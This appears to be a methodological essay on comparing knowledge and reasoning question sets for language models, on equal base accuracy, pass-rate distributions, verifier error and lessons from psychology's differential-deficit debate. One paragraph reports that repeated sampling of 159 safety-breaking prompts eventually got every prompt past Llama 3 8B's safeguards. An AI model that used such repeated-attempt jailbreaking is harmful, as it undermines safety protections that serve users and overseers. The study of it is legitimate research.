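# Matching knowledge tasks and reasoning tasks for difficulty in language model experiments

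## What is being compared and what has to be equal

Researchers who study language models often compare questions that require recalling a stored fact with questions that require working out an answer. The comparison means little unless the two sets are about equally hard for the model under test. For example, one question might ask for the day and month an obscure engraver was born, and another might be an algebra problem from a mathematics competition. A researcher asks the same model each question several hundred times, and it answers each one correctly 30% of the time.

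Even though the scores match, the failures may need different remedies. The algebra problem contains everything the model needs to solve it, and some of the model's attempts already include a correct derivation, so a checker that can follow algebra can pick out a good attempt and discard the rest. The question about the engraver contains no information from which the model could work out the date. If the model's weights don't contain the date after training, the model can at best guess it, and someone with a register of births must then recognise the correct guess. Comparing the two kinds of question tests whether a checker can supply knowledge that a model lacks, or can only bring out what the model can already produce.

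### The basic terms

The generator is the language model that produces candidate answers. The verifier checks those answers, and can be an answer key, a program that runs tests on code, or a trained model. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) also includes verifiers that share parameters with the generator. Such a verifier has no outside record, such as a register of births, to check facts against. An oracle verifier never makes mistakes; the usual example is an exact answer key. The base model is the generator before any verifier has selected its answers or shaped its training. Parametric knowledge means the facts stored in a model's weights, as opposed to facts in the prompt.

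The pass rate of a question is the probability that one sampled answer to it is correct, and base accuracy is the base model's average pass rate over a set of questions. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single question with pass rate p and independent samples,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

which for p = 0.3 and ten samples gives 1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97. Best-of-N is the practical cousin of this measure: the generator produces N answers and the researcher keeps the one that the verifier scores highest. With an oracle verifier, best-of-N accuracy equals pass@N. With a weaker verifier it falls short, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) reports from earlier experiments that pass@k under an oracle keeps rising with more samples, while best-of-N with a trained reward model tends to level off.

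An oracle verifier with ten samples succeeds 97% of the time on both the engraver question and the algebra question. Results for the two can differ only when the verifier makes mistakes, or when a researcher uses it to train the model and then tests the model on other questions. Rewarding a sound derivation might strengthen a method that also works on the next problem, while rewarding a correct date might teach the model only that date.

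Guessing can also raise pass@k on facts the model doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) counts 364 wrong birthdays for every right one. A model that picks dates blindly therefore has a pass rate of about 0.27%, and its pass@256 is 1 − (364/365)^256, or roughly one half. An oracle verifier would find about half the birthdays in a set even if the model knew none of them, and all of that information would come from the answer key. The model gets the engraver's date right 30% of the time, about a hundred times the rate of blind guessing, so its weights must hold some information about the date. Facts missing from the weights have pass rates close to that of blind guessing, but a set that averages 30% can contain many of them if its other questions are easy.

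### Whether a verifier can add knowledge

Most of the evidence on this question comes from mathematics and code. In the usual set-up, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a verifier scores each sampled answer 1 or 0, and training makes the answers that scored 1 more probable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained this way with their base models. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. They interpret this to mean that training with a verifier makes good derivations more frequent without adding new ones,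 whereas distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one, can add them.

Lucky guesses could produce the same curves. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's derivations on the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and found at least one sound derivation for 24 out of 25. A bare date can't be checked this way, because it looks the same whether the model recalled it or guessed it.

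The conclusion about mathematics is disputed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training has nothing to reinforce when no sample for a problem is correct, but argues that a curriculum can get a model past that limit. It also gives a rule for interpreting the curves. If pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k stays the same, training has shifted probability among answers the base model could already reach. If previously unsolved problems become solvable with the same number of samples, training has raised the limit.

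The work on facts is more recent. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier reinforcement learning for question answering let models consult outside documents. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) allowed neither documents nor written-out reasoning. They rewarded three models for correct short answers and removed from the test set every question about a fact that also occurred in training. Accuracy still rose by about 27% in relative terms, so the reward had done more than teach particular facts. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the trained models did as well with one or two samples as the base models did with 16 or 32, and most of the gap had closed by 256 samples. This resembles the pattern in mathematics. But the trained models also correctly answered 6–13% of the questions for which 128 samples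 from the base model had contained no correct answer. Yang and colleagues think the weights already held these facts, but at very low probability.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) support that reading in *Inside-Out*. They drew 1,000 answers per question from three models and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to judge answers from each model's internal states. In about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced the correct answer. Best-of-N cannot recover these facts because the correct answer is never among the sampled answers. The theory in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also supports this reading. It shows that a reward model built from a language model's own probabilities can separate right answers from wrong ones even when that language model cannot generate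 the right ones.

Models can be better at judging answers than producing them, but for different reasons on reasoning tasks and knowledge tasks. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish a computational gap, which exists because checking a solution is often easier than finding it, from a factual gap, which resembles a person recognising a name they could not have recalled. They taught models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and every model learned to confirm a fact before it learned to state it. All of those facts were in the training text, however. A verifier trained on the same text as the generator may recognise a fact the generator fails to state, but only if that text contained it.

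Comparing the results of Yue and colleagues with those of Yang and colleagues doesn't show how derivations and facts respond to a verifier, because the two experiments differ in too many other ways. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues started from models without instruction tuning and rewarded exact final answers, while Yang and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models and used another language model as judge.

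### How hard a question is, and why the model fails it

How difficult a question is depends on who is answering it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) measures difficulty for a particular model by that model's pass rate, and *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) uses the share of a fixed group of models that get the question wrong. Difficulty grades written for people are a poor substitute for these measurements. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), average model accuracy on French trivia fell from 0.60 on beginner questions to 0.48 on expert ones, so the grades are somewhat informative. But on the topics the models handled worst, their accuracy stayed close to chance at every grade, while the accuracy of five French speakers declined gradually. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three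 human judgments had got wrong. Matching two sets of questions for difficulty therefore requires measuring the pass rates of the model in the experiment.

Knowledge dependence concerns why a model fails and is separate from its pass rate. A task is knowledge-bound when failures come mainly from a missing or unretrieved fact, and reasoning-bound when they come mainly from errors in working out the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and got three wrong dates in three attempts. They also asked it how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. The observed pass rate was zero on both questions. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that spells the word out before answering, counts the letters reliably, but spelling things out cannot supply a missing birthday. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had earlier distinguished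 arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, from systematic ones such as the results of arithmetic.

The words "or unretrieved" are there because models can fail to recall facts they have encoded. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, giving each model the source text up to the point where the answer appears. A fact counted as encoded if the model then supplied the answer more than half the time without reasoning first. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% of the facts by this test, yet without reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when asked ordinary questions. More obscure facts may be encoded less often, since Wikipedia is likely to be in any training corpus. When models built for extended reasoning were allowed to think first, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but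 not recalled directly, compared with at most 20% of those they had not encoded. An improvement from thinking is therefore weak evidence that a task was reasoning-bound.

### What has to be equal

For a fair comparison, the knowledge set and the reasoning set must have the same base accuracy, answer format and ease of verification. Ease of verification means how well the given verifier separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

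Unequal base accuracy can make a verifier seem unable to improve factual recall. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on several sets of factual questions, its accuracy rose from 21.4% to 34.1% on Natural Questions but went from 4.2% to 3.9% on SimpleQA, a deliberately hard set. The Natural Questions result shows that verifiers can improve factual recall, but someone who compared only SimpleQA with a mathematics set with 30% starting accuracy would see a gain only in mathematics and conclude that they cannot. Yang and colleagues attribute the SimpleQA result to the scarcity of correct samples to reward. The model may also lack most of the SimpleQA facts, and at such a low starting accuracy both explanations predict the same flat result.

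Different answer formats distort the comparison because some make guessing easier. If the factual questions offer four options while the algebra problems require a free answer, a model that knows none of the facts still scores 25% by guessing, and its pass@10 is 1 − 0.75^10, about 94%. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the model could recall nearly every fact given enough attempts. Format also changes which questions look hard. Calderon and colleagues asked for each fact in both directions (where a band first played, and which band first played there). In free answers, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the direction of the source text and 74% in reverse. In multiple choice, the reverse questions were no harder for any of the 13 models and were easier for nine.

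The same samples can support opposite conclusions depending on how easily correct answers can be verified. Gekhman and colleagues' models answered 21.2% of questions correctly when they gave their single most probable answer, decoded word by word. Using the probe to select from 1,000 samples raised that to 23.7%, and using an answer key raised it to 44.3%. A researcher who used the probe for facts and an answer key for algebra would naturally conclude that repeated sampling hardly helps with facts. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that part of the answer key's advantage may be luck, since it also accepts correct guesses. Ease of verification also depends on the wrong candidates. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

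These conditions are linked. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that trained verifiers recognise correct answers more often on easier problems, so if the knowledge and reasoning tasks differ in base accuracy, their verifier error rates will differ too.

Many tasks require both knowledge and reasoning. To say how old an engraver was on the day of a certain battle, a model needs to recall two dates and subtract one from the other, and a wrong answer doesn't show whether the error was in a date or in the subtraction. Davidson and colleagues used only facts that take a single step to recall for this reason.

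## Why equal average accuracy is not enough

Two sets of questions can have the same average accuracy, yet the same change in ability can shift their accuracy by very different amounts. Psychologists studying schizophrenia recognized this in the 1970s. They would give patients and healthy volunteers two tests, such as a memory test and a vocabulary test, and see on which one the patients fell further behind. If it was the memory test, they concluded that the illness damages memory in particular. They called such a result a differential deficit.

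Loren and Jean Chapman came to doubt many of these results, including some of their own. Patients with schizophrenia tend to do worse than healthy people on almost every kind of task, and Chapman and Chapman recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1984) that the field was full of contradictory findings. In *Problems in the Measurement of Cognitive Deficit* (1973), they argued that a weakness affecting every ability will produce a bigger gap between patients and healthy people on whichever test measures ability more sharply, whatever that test is about. They judged that this artefact clouded most of the several dozen studies of differential deficit that appeared each year.

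Experiments on verifiers have the same design. The two tests are factual questions and algebra problems, and the two groups are the model with its verifier and the model without it.

### How a general change passes for a specific one

Suppose an illness weakens every ability equally, lowering the log-odds of a correct answer by 1 on every question. (The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50% and about 2.9 when p is 95%.) Healthy people average 50% on both a memory test and a vocabulary test. They have a 50% chance of answering each memory question correctly, but a 95% chance on half the vocabulary questions and a 5% chance on the other half.

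The patients' chance of answering each memory question correctly falls from 50% to 27%. On vocabulary, it falls from 95% to 87% for the easy questions and from 5% to 2% for the hard ones, for an average of 45%. The patients therefore trail by 23 points on memory and 5 points on vocabulary. A researcher who had matched the tests on average score would wrongly report a memory deficit.

A change in ability has little effect on scores for questions that people almost always or almost never get right. The Chapmans similarly wrote in 1984 that the largest gaps on real tests appear when the tests have high reliability and widely varying scores, and that such tests tend to consist of questions of medium difficulty. Reliability is the extent to which differences between people's scores reflect lasting differences between the people rather than luck.

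Their remedy was to match the two tests on reliability, on the shape of the distribution of people's scores, and on the mean, variance and shape of the distribution of question difficulty. All these measurements should come from healthy people alone. If patients' scores were also used to choose the questions, the deficit under study would already have influenced the choice. In language model experiments, the base model takes the place of the healthy people, so a researcher should match the question sets using only the base model's pass rates, not the trained model's.

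The Chapmans later proposed measuring a test's sensitivity to ability by its true-score variance, which is the variance of people's scores multiplied by the test's reliability. *The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition* uses this measure in a study of how anxiety affects verbal and spatial memory. In both tasks, people judge whether the current item matches the one three steps earlier. The true-score variance was 33 for the verbal task and 49 for the spatial one, but the paper treats the tasks as equally sensitive because the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that they are equal, because the spatial value is almost 50% larger and a comparison with about two dozen people can easily miss a difference of that size.

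### Objections to matching

Psychologists call this sharpness discriminating power, and it is only one possible cause of a false differential deficit. *Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes* (Baron and Treiman, 1980) lists two more. One group may be more familiar with the material or the task, or an apparent difference in one ability may come from a difference in a broader or narrower one. *Measuring Specific, Rather than Generalized, Cognitive Deficits and Maximizing Between-Group Effect Size* (Silverstein, 2008) mentions sedation and low motivation as influences on patients' scores that are unrelated to the mental process being tested. Language models have similar problems, which matching pass rates does not remove. A model may have seen the algebra problems in training, or a limit on output length may cut off its derivations but not its one-word answers.

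A more basic criticism is that matching changes what the tests measure. Knight and Silverstein (2001), in *A process-oriented approach for averting confounds resulting from general performance deficiencies*, argued that adjusting tests until their statistical properties agree inevitably mixes up the mental processes behind the scores, so the result has no clear theoretical meaning. For example, suppose the base model solves 60% of a set of algebra problems and the researcher wants 30%. The researcher could lower the score by making the numbers longer, but many of the new failures would be multiplication errors, so the set would partly stop being a test of algebra.

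Knight and Silverstein also disputed the link between a test's reliability and the size of the gap between groups, citing evidence that changing the reliability can either widen or narrow the gap. A test can become more reliable without widening the gap if it measures more precisely something on which the groups don't differ, such as years of schooling. They proposed designing experiments around the process under study instead. If a theory predicts that a particular fault should *improve* performance in some condition, and patients do better there, a general weakness can't explain the result.

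Strauss (2001) defended the psychometric approach in the same journal issue, in *Demonstrating specific cognitive deficits*. Deficits rarely occur alone, so showing that one is specific means comparing the group difference on the test of interest with the group difference on a control test. That comparison is ambiguous unless the two tests have similar discriminating power. Knight and Silverstein's criticism doesn't remove this ambiguity, but it shows that matching can introduce another, so a researcher who matches tests by altering the questions has to check that they still test the same thing. Selecting from a large pool of existing questions is safer, although it has a drawback that becomes important below.

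*Limitations of true score variance to measure discriminating power* (2010) tested the Chapmans' single number, true-score variance, by simulating two groups taking free-response and multiple-choice tests that varied in difficulty, reliability, score variance and number of questions. Because the abilities were simulated, the study could compute an ideal index of discriminating power. True-score variance explained only about 10% of the variation in that index, so two tests with equal true-score variance may differ considerably in how well they distinguish levels of ability. This is a reason not to match tasks on true-score variance, but it doesn't weaken the Chapmans' original warning.

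Poorly chosen difficulty can also hide a real deficit. *Evidence of Systematic Attenuation in the Measurement of Cognitive Deficits in Schizophrenia* examined a common memory task in which people report whether an item matches the one shown a set number of steps before. Most versions suited the patients but were too easy for healthy people, so they measured healthy people's ability imprecisely. In simulations, tasks made up mainly of easy versions shrank the apparent group difference by as much as 50%. Similarly, a verifier that helps with factual recall would look weaker than it is if the model already answered nearly every question in the factual set correctly.

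Controlling for performance has sometimes changed the conclusion of a line of research. Many studies had reported that people with schizophrenia are poor at judging whether their own answers are right. *Confidence in visual detection, familiarity and recollection judgments is preserved in schizophrenia* controlled for performance on the three underlying tasks and found no such deficit in any of them, although its authors had expected one for recollection. Studies of whether a language model can judge its own answers face the same difficulty, since a model may seem poor at judging its factual answers only because fewer of them are right.

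A match made with one group of test takers may also not hold for another. *The Role of Psychometrics in Individual Differences Research in Cognition* describes a test of attention that was noticeably less reliable among healthy people than among patients. That difference in reliability alone could explain why the test's scores correlated more strongly with another test's among patients. Likewise, two sets that match for one base model may not match for its next release, so the researcher has to measure them again.

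Researchers can measure a language model's pass rate on a question directly, by asking it the same question as many times as the budget allows. This is an advantage over research on people, where psychologists can't usefully ask someone the same question 200 times and have to infer its difficulty from many people's answers. Only reliability in the Chapmans' sense still requires a population of respondents, so measuring it for language models means fitting item response models to the answers of many models.

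### Two sets with 30% base accuracy

Variation in pass rates across questions has a large effect once the model gets more than one attempt per question. Suppose the base model averages 30% on each of two sets of 100 questions. In the uniform set, every question has a pass rate of 0.3. In the all-or-none set, 30 questions have a pass rate of 1 and the other 70 have a pass rate of 0. With one attempt per question, the model gets about 30 right in each set, so the two sets can't be told apart by score.

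With ten attempts and an oracle verifier, pass@10 in the uniform set is about 97%, as it was for the engraver question. In the all-or-none set, the model solves the same 30 questions as before, so pass@10 is still 30%. Someone who had checked only base accuracy, and whose factual questions happened to be all-or-none, would conclude that repeated sampling greatly improves accuracy on algebra but not on factual questions.

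The general formula averages the single-question formula over the set:

pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k],

where p is the pass rate of a question and E denotes the average over questions. Both *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) and Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, build on it. Extra attempts are worth less on a question the model already tends to get right, so spreading the pass rates apart while keeping their average fixed can only lower pass@k. The uniform and all-or-none sets are the two extremes. Any set with 30% base accuracy has a pass@10 somewhere between 30% and 97%, and base accuracy gives no indication of where.

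| Pass rates in the set | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions at 0.3 | 30% | 97% | 100% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 0.6 | 30% | 85% | 98% |
| Bunched near 0 and near 1 | 30% | 62% | 81% |
| 30% of questions at 1, 70% at 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

(The third row uses a beta distribution with parameters 0.3 and 0.7.)

Real sets of mathematics problems have a good deal of mass near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues analysed the attempts of the Pythia models, a family of small open models, at 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. For any one problem the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially, as (1 − p)^k. But the success rate over the whole set improved much more slowly, following a power law:

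−log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b).

They proved that this happens when the density of pass rates near zero behaves like p^(b − 1) and, under mild conditions, only then. The quantity on the left is close to the share of unsolved problems once that share is small. Ten times as many attempts cut the unsolved share to a tenth when b = 1, but only to about half when b = 0.3, as in the third row of the table. The Pythia models are very weak by current standards, and many of their pass rates were below 0.01. The exponents would be different for a current model, but the theorem doesn't depend on the model.

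It also explains the exceptions. The same analysis included 159 prompts designed to make models break their safety rules. Most of the models tested also followed a power law on these prompts, but Llama 3 8B's resistance fell faster with repeated attempts than any power law allows. Every prompt worked on it within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no tail of nearly impossible prompts to slow the decline.

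For factual questions, pass rates near zero matter most. If the model has a pass rate of exactly 0 on some questions, the curve levels off below 100%. If it can answer them very rarely, the curve keeps rising slowly. These cases are hard to tell apart in practice, because a question with a pass rate of 0.005 has a 61% chance of yielding no correct answer in 100 samples. With 1,000 samples, the model would have a 99% chance of answering that question correctly at least once.

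Schaeffer and colleagues offer a partial solution. They count the questions whose pass rates are too low to measure with the samples taken, then fit a distribution of pass rates that puts the same share of questions below that limit. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this gave about a tenth of the relative error of the usual curve fit. But the fitted distributions are smooth, so the method assumes that the unresolved questions have small positive pass rates. It can forecast a curve for mathematics, but it can't distinguish factual questions the model would very rarely answer correctly from those it could never answer correctly.

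The all-or-none set exaggerates how factual recall behaves. Yang and colleagues' base models answered more of the Natural Questions as the number of samples grew, which would be impossible if every pass rate were 0 or 1. Researchers have to measure how close factual questions come to that extreme, compared with algebra problems of the same average difficulty.

### Guessing over many attempts

Multiple choice makes the distribution of pass rates look better than it is. For a model that guesses at random among m options, the expected score after k attempts is

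1 − (1 − 1/m)^k.

With ten attempts, this guessing floor is 94% for four-option questions, as given in the previous section, and 65% for ten-option questions. Examiners often correct for guessing by rescaling scores so that chance performance counts as zero, which works reasonably well for a single attempt. But after ten attempts at four-option questions, random guessing scores less than six points below a perfect score, and rescaling such a small range mostly magnifies noise.

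A model with 30% base accuracy on a set of four-option factual questions is guessing on almost all of them. If it recalls a share x of the answers and guesses the rest, then x + (1 − x)/4 = 0.3, which gives x = 1/15, or about 7 answers in 100. Pass@10 on this set is 95%, close to the 97% for a set of algebra problems that each have a pass rate of 0.3. The two sets would have the same base accuracy and nearly the same repeated-sampling curve, even though the model can work out every algebra problem some of the time and only guesses on most of the factual questions.

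This calculation assumes that the model guesses independently on each attempt, which real models may not do. A model that always chooses option C on questions it can't answer will get the same quarter or so of them right every time, so its pass@10 on them is 25%, the same as its accuracy. Shuffling the options between attempts makes its guesses random again, which can raise pass@10 on these questions from 25% to 94%. Many experimenters would not think to report how they ordered the options.

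### Choosing what to match

Matching the whole distribution of pass rates, as the Chapmans' recipe suggests, creates a different problem. Best-of-N accuracy with an oracle verifier equals pass@N, so two sets with identical distributions of pass rates will show identical gains for every N. If a researcher builds such sets and finds that an oracle helps equally with facts and algebra, the matching guaranteed that result.

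That leaves fallible verifiers and training, as it did for the engraver and algebra questions. Suppose that every question in both sets has a pass rate of 0.3. A trained verifier accepts 90% of correct derivations and 10% of incorrect ones, but 60% of correct dates and 40% of incorrect ones. If the researcher picks at random among the accepted answers, 79% of the chosen derivations and 39% of the chosen dates are correct. Since the two sets had equal pass rates, the whole difference comes from the verifier. The verifier is informative in both cases, because it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. *More Bang for the Buck* uses an equivalent condition, that the rates of false rejection and false acceptance add up to less than 1.

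Training also requires matched distributions, even with a flawless verifier. A reward can shift probability from worse answers to better ones only if the model produces some of each. On a question with a pass rate of 0.3, eight samples will include both right and wrong answers about 94% of the time, but on questions in the all-or-none set they never will. Training directly on that set would therefore achieve nothing, while training on the uniform set might achieve a lot, even though base accuracy is the same on both. Before attributing a difference in training gains to the distinction between facts and reasoning, the researcher has to make sure that both sets offered the same opportunities to learn.

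Other hypotheses are about the distribution of accuracy across questions. One such hypothesis is that repeated sampling is more likely to miss correct facts entirely than correct derivations. The evidence for this would be that, at equal base accuracy, the factual set has more questions with accuracy near zero and a lower pass@k. Matching the distributions would remove that evidence, so it is better to match only the average accuracy and the answer format, and to report the shape of each distribution as a result.

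The same danger arises less obviously when a researcher picks matching questions from a large pool. Suppose the researcher keeps only facts and algebra problems with pass rates between 0.2 and 0.4. The two sets will match very well, but when questions call for free-form answers, this selection removes nearly all the facts missing from the model's weights, because their pass rates are close to blind guessing, as the previous section explained. The remaining facts are half-remembered. An experiment on them can show whether a verifier helps a model retrieve what it partly knows, but it can't answer the original question of whether a verifier can supply knowledge the model lacks.

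Matching by selection therefore means dropping the questions with a pass rate near zero, and statistical care can't make up for losing them. A researcher studying missing knowledge has to keep those questions and compare, for example, facts the base model never produced in 1,000 samples with algebra problems it never solved in 1,000 samples. An oracle that only selects among those samples will fail on both by definition. If training on other questions then lets the model solve some of the algebra problems but produce none of the facts, the starting pass rates can't explain the difference, at least as far as 1,000 samples can measure them.

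### Equal starting points and the choice of scale

Matching the average does have one definite benefit, which is that it shows which set gained more, whatever the scale. When the starting points differ, the answer may depend on whether gains are measured in percentage points, log-odds or relative terms, and none of these is the one correct scale. Suppose that a verifier raises accuracy on facts from 5% to 15% and on algebra from 50% to 65%. Algebra gained more in percentage points (15 against 10), but facts gained more in log-odds (about 1.2 against 0.6) and in relative terms (accuracy tripled on facts and rose by less than a third on algebra).

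Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised this problem for research on memory. He imagined an experiment in which people recall material after 5 or 20 seconds, under two learning conditions, and recall drops by more percentage points in one condition than in the other. Whether people forget faster in that condition depends on how the probability of recall, which the researcher measures, is related to the amount of information in memory. The curve connecting the two is usually unknown. Loftus drew four plausible curves. With the same data, forgetting was faster in that condition under two of them, equally fast under the third, and slower under the fourth.

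Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, use an everyday example. On a 100 km journey, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, so two changes that are equal in speed can differ in time saved. They call a difference between differences, or interaction, removable if some rescaling that preserves order can make it vanish. It is not removable if the set that started lower ends up higher. Of 66 interactions in the 2008 volume of one journal on ageing, they could classify only four as not removable. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* warns that the problem is especially likely with yes-or-no outcomes and with scores that have a floor and a ceiling. Both conditions apply to a language model's accuracy.

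Equal starting points avoid most of this. If accuracy on facts rises from 30% to 36% and accuracy on algebra rises from 30% to 45%, algebra gained more in percentage points, in log-odds and on any other scale that preserves order, because both started at the same value and algebra ended higher. The ratio of the two gains still depends on the scale. Algebra gained two and a half times as much in percentage points, but the ratio is different in log-odds.

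However, the starting points must really be equal. Wagenmakers and colleagues call this case "borderline nonremovable" because the whole argument depends on an equality that the researcher has to establish from data, and failing to find a significant difference doesn't establish it. If a model answers each of 100 facts and 100 algebra problems once and gets 30 right in both sets, the true accuracies could still plausibly differ by up to 13 points in either direction. Sampling each question many times reduces that uncertainty, but choosing questions based on a few samples introduces another error. Apparent equality near 0% or 100% is even weaker evidence, because large differences in ability barely change the scores there.

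The ranking may not show which ability improved more, as the earlier memory and vocabulary tests illustrate. Both started at 50%. If a treatment raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 1 on every question, the average rises to 73% on memory and 55% on vocabulary. Memory gains more accuracy on any scale, even though the treatment has the same effect on every question. Rescaling the two averages can't reveal this, because accuracy rises with ability along a different curve on each test. To conclude that a verifier improved a model's algebra more than its recall of facts, and not just its algebra score more than its fact score, a researcher needs to match the spread of pass rates as well as the average.

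## Comparisons between existing knowledge and reasoning tests

The easiest way to compare knowledge with reasoning is to use existing questions. A researcher can run a model on a published trivia test and a published mathematics test, or sort one large collection into knowledge and reasoning questions. Because the questions were not written for this comparison, the two sets usually differ in difficulty, answer format and ease of checking.

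### How well models judge their own answers

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, studied whether a language model can improve by checking its own work. Each model answered every question 128 times and graded each answer, and the researchers discarded those with low grades. They defined the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. The gap is zero when the grades don't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

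The researchers expected no gap on trivia, because a model can state a fact only if its training included that fact, and checking the answer would then add little. As they expected, no model gained as much as one point on Natural Questions from grading its own answers. The Qwen-2 model with 7 billion parameters was right 29% of the time on the 3,610 questions, and its grades added 0.8 points. On GSM8K, it was right 76% of the time, and its grades added 4.7 points.

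This model's base accuracy differed greatly between the two tests, but that probably doesn't fully explain the difference in gains. GSM8K left less room for improvement, yet the gain there was larger, at about 20% of the remaining errors against 1% on Natural Questions. The two smaller Llama-2 models scored higher on Natural Questions than on GSM8K, with 26% against 12% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 41% against 22% for the 13-billion version. When these models kept only the fifth of their answers that they graded highest, their accuracy still rose by 2 to 3 points on GSM8K, while the change on Natural Questions was between −1 and 0.8 points.

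A more serious problem is that the tests differ in how easily models can check their answers. On Natural Questions, the grade was the probability that the model would call an answer "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". On GSM8K, Song and colleagues also had models write out a justification before grading, or compare answers in pairs in a knockout tournament. When Qwen-1.5 14B kept only the fifth of its answers that it graded highest, one-word verdicts lowered its GSM8K accuracy by 5.6 points, while written justifications raised it by 1.8. Someone who had tried only one-word verdicts on that model would have concluded that it couldn't improve at mathematics either. GSM8K answers also included their working, which gave the models more to check.

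A gap near zero doesn't show that a task is knowledge-bound, because reasoning tasks can have one too. The same study included 288 small sudoku puzzles, which are easy to check in principle because the rules are simple. Qwen-2 7B solved 2% of them and gained nothing from grading its own answers. The 72-billion-parameter version solved 9%, and grading its own answers raised that by 17 percentage points. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models lacked the reasoning needed even to check a grid. Factual tasks can also show a gap under tighter control, as Davidson and colleagues found using invented facts.

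### Sorting questions by what they require

A single test often mixes questions that need recall with questions that need reasoning, so some researchers label each question rather than the whole test. Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this for 11 biomedical tests in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*. Using a medical test whose questions experts had already labeled, they trained PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, to predict the label from the question. It classified 32.8% of the questions in the 11 tests as needing complex reasoning.

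That figure is imprecise because the classifier makes errors. On 100 held-out questions, half of each kind, the classifier agreed with the expert labels 81% of the time. A medical expert who labelled the same questions agreed with those labels 79% of the time, so the distinction between the two kinds is itself unclear. On another 100 questions from the other tests, the expert agreed with 85% of the classifier's labels. If the classifier mislabels 19% of each kind of question, as in the first check, the true share of reasoning questions is about 22%. If it is wrong about 15% of the questions it gives each label, as in the second check, the true share is about 38%.

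The labels may also partly reflect length. A formula using only a question's word count predicted the expert label 72% of the time. For example, one question labelled knowledge asks which element causes a certain livestock disease, while one labelled reasoning describes a mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a tractor, gives his temperature, pulse and blood pressure, mentions his contracted pupils, and asks for the best treatment. Answering the second question requires recognising pesticide poisoning and knowing the antidote, so a model could easily get it wrong because it lacks a fact.

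Every model tested did worse on the reasoning questions than on the knowledge questions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% on knowledge and 64% on reasoning, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 48% and 36%. Thapa and colleagues conclude that current models are weaker at medical reasoning. The gap could also come from answer format, because the number of options varies across the 11 tests, from three in PubMedQA to as many as ten in MMLU-Pro. If reasoning questions come more often from tests with many options, models would guess correctly less often on them, which would lower the reasoning score.

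The unequal starting points also affect a second finding. Thapa and colleagues began each model's response with a wrong suggestion and measured how far its accuracy fell. They report larger falls on reasoning questions, measured relative to starting accuracy. MedReason-8B, a medical model, fell from 54.9% to 28.1% on knowledge and from 41.2% to 16.8% on reasoning. Its relative fall was larger on reasoning (59% against 49%), but its fall in percentage points was larger on knowledge (26.8 against 24.4). Loftus described this problem of scale for memory experiments.

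A language model can also do the labelling. *MediQAl* (2025) used GPT-4o to label French medical questions as "Understanding" or "Reasoning", and its authors then reviewed ten questions per medical subject in each task, five with each label. Five questions per label are enough to notice a serious problem with the labelling prompt, but too few to estimate the error rate for a subject.

In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted 24 whole benchmarks into a knowledge group of 8 and a reasoning group of 16, according to what most of the questions in each require. They present the labels as tendencies and acknowledge mixed cases, but some of the choices are still debatable. MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, is in the knowledge group, although Thapa and colleagues drew some of their reasoning questions from it. QASC is also in the knowledge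 group, although its designers wrote it to test whether a model can combine facts.

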